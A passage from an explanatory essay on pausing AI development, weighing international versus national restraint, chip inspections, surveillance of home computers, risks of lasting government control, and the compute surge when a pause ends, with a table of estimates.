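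He thinks lasting restraint has to be international because a catastrophically dangerous AI would threaten every country, wherever it was built, and because a government will probably not hold back for long unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China joined the pause but nobody enforced it elsewhere, they expect the next country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

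Military data centres would be especially hard to inspect. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But counting chips would be less informative than counting missiles, because newly published methods let the same chips do three times as much each year.

This argues against relying on one country for decades, but it doesn't rule out a short national pause. One government can also do most of the preparation alone. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring technology and requiring AI companies to report what their models can do. These steps wouldn't slow AI by themselves, but they would make it quicker to impose a limit later.

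### Enforcement in people's homes

Many people who accept inspections of data centres would object to inspections of their homes. A government that watched home computers closely enough to detect AI research would also see a great deal of private activity, and almost all of the people it watched, such as gamers, students and artists, would be doing nothing wrong. The most dangerous work would probably still be in large data centres.

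Scher and colleagues largely agree. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to do so. They argue that restricting research now, which would limit the work of perhaps ten thousand specialists, would keep home computers from becoming dangerous, so governments would never need to search the homes of a hundred million people.

Restricting research is probably the better choice if a government has to make one, but it works only if the restrictions hold in every country with good researchers. A country acting alone could restrict its own specialists for years and still find that foreign discoveries had made it possible to build dangerous AI on its citizens' graphics cards.

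### Control without an end date

The members of a worldwide system that could stop anyone from training AI might not want to give up that power. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge at first and let the halt last as long as necessary. Their possible conditions for ending it include years of success in alignment research and agreement among experts that the methods work. A government that wanted to keep its powers could always say that the experts had not yet agreed. It could also use lists of researchers and records of who runs which software against its critics. Enforcement might go as far as military force against a country that broke the rules, which would risk war.

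The researchers admit that parts of their plan could serve authoritarian governments. They answer that uncontrolled development is more dangerous, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence with hardly any public oversight. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts some nuclear research. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, openness about how officials use them, and control by several countries.

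How convincing this is depends on what one expects from AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence is near and would concentrate power will see the agreement as the smaller risk, but someone who thinks it is decades away will see new powers taking effect immediately to guard against a danger that might never come. The precedents can also be used against the agreement, since governments have kept many surveillance powers long after the emergencies that justified them.

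A national slowdown carries less of this risk because voters can repeal the law and people can leave the country, but it would also achieve less for the same reasons.

### A surge when the pause ends

We can put rough numbers on compute overhang, the worry that companies would jump ahead all at once when a pause ended. If AI capacity grows 2.5 times a year and better methods reduce the compute needed threefold, a two-year pause would increase the effective compute of the next training run by roughly these amounts:

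| | Companies keep adding chips | No new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Research continues | 56 times | 9 times |
| Research stops | 6 times | No increase |

Without a pause, developers would have gone through the same 56-fold increase in several steps and had a chance to find problems at each one. The objection is therefore serious, even though the pause adds no computing power. The surge would probably be smaller than the table shows, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, and methods may improve more slowly without large experiments.

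The simplest remedy is to lift the limit gradually. Under the agreement, governments could change the thresholds to allow runs three times larger, study the resulting models, and then decide whether to continue. A construction halt like the one in the Sanders bill would also keep domestic hardware from accumulating.

Both remedies are harder for a country that has paused alone. Its rivals would have kept building and might have overtaken it, so its companies and generals would want to use every available chip at once.

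The same hardware creates a risk during an international pause, because a country that abandoned the agreement could start training before others had time to react. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the AI services they already use. Their proposal relies instead on inspections and the threat of enforcement.
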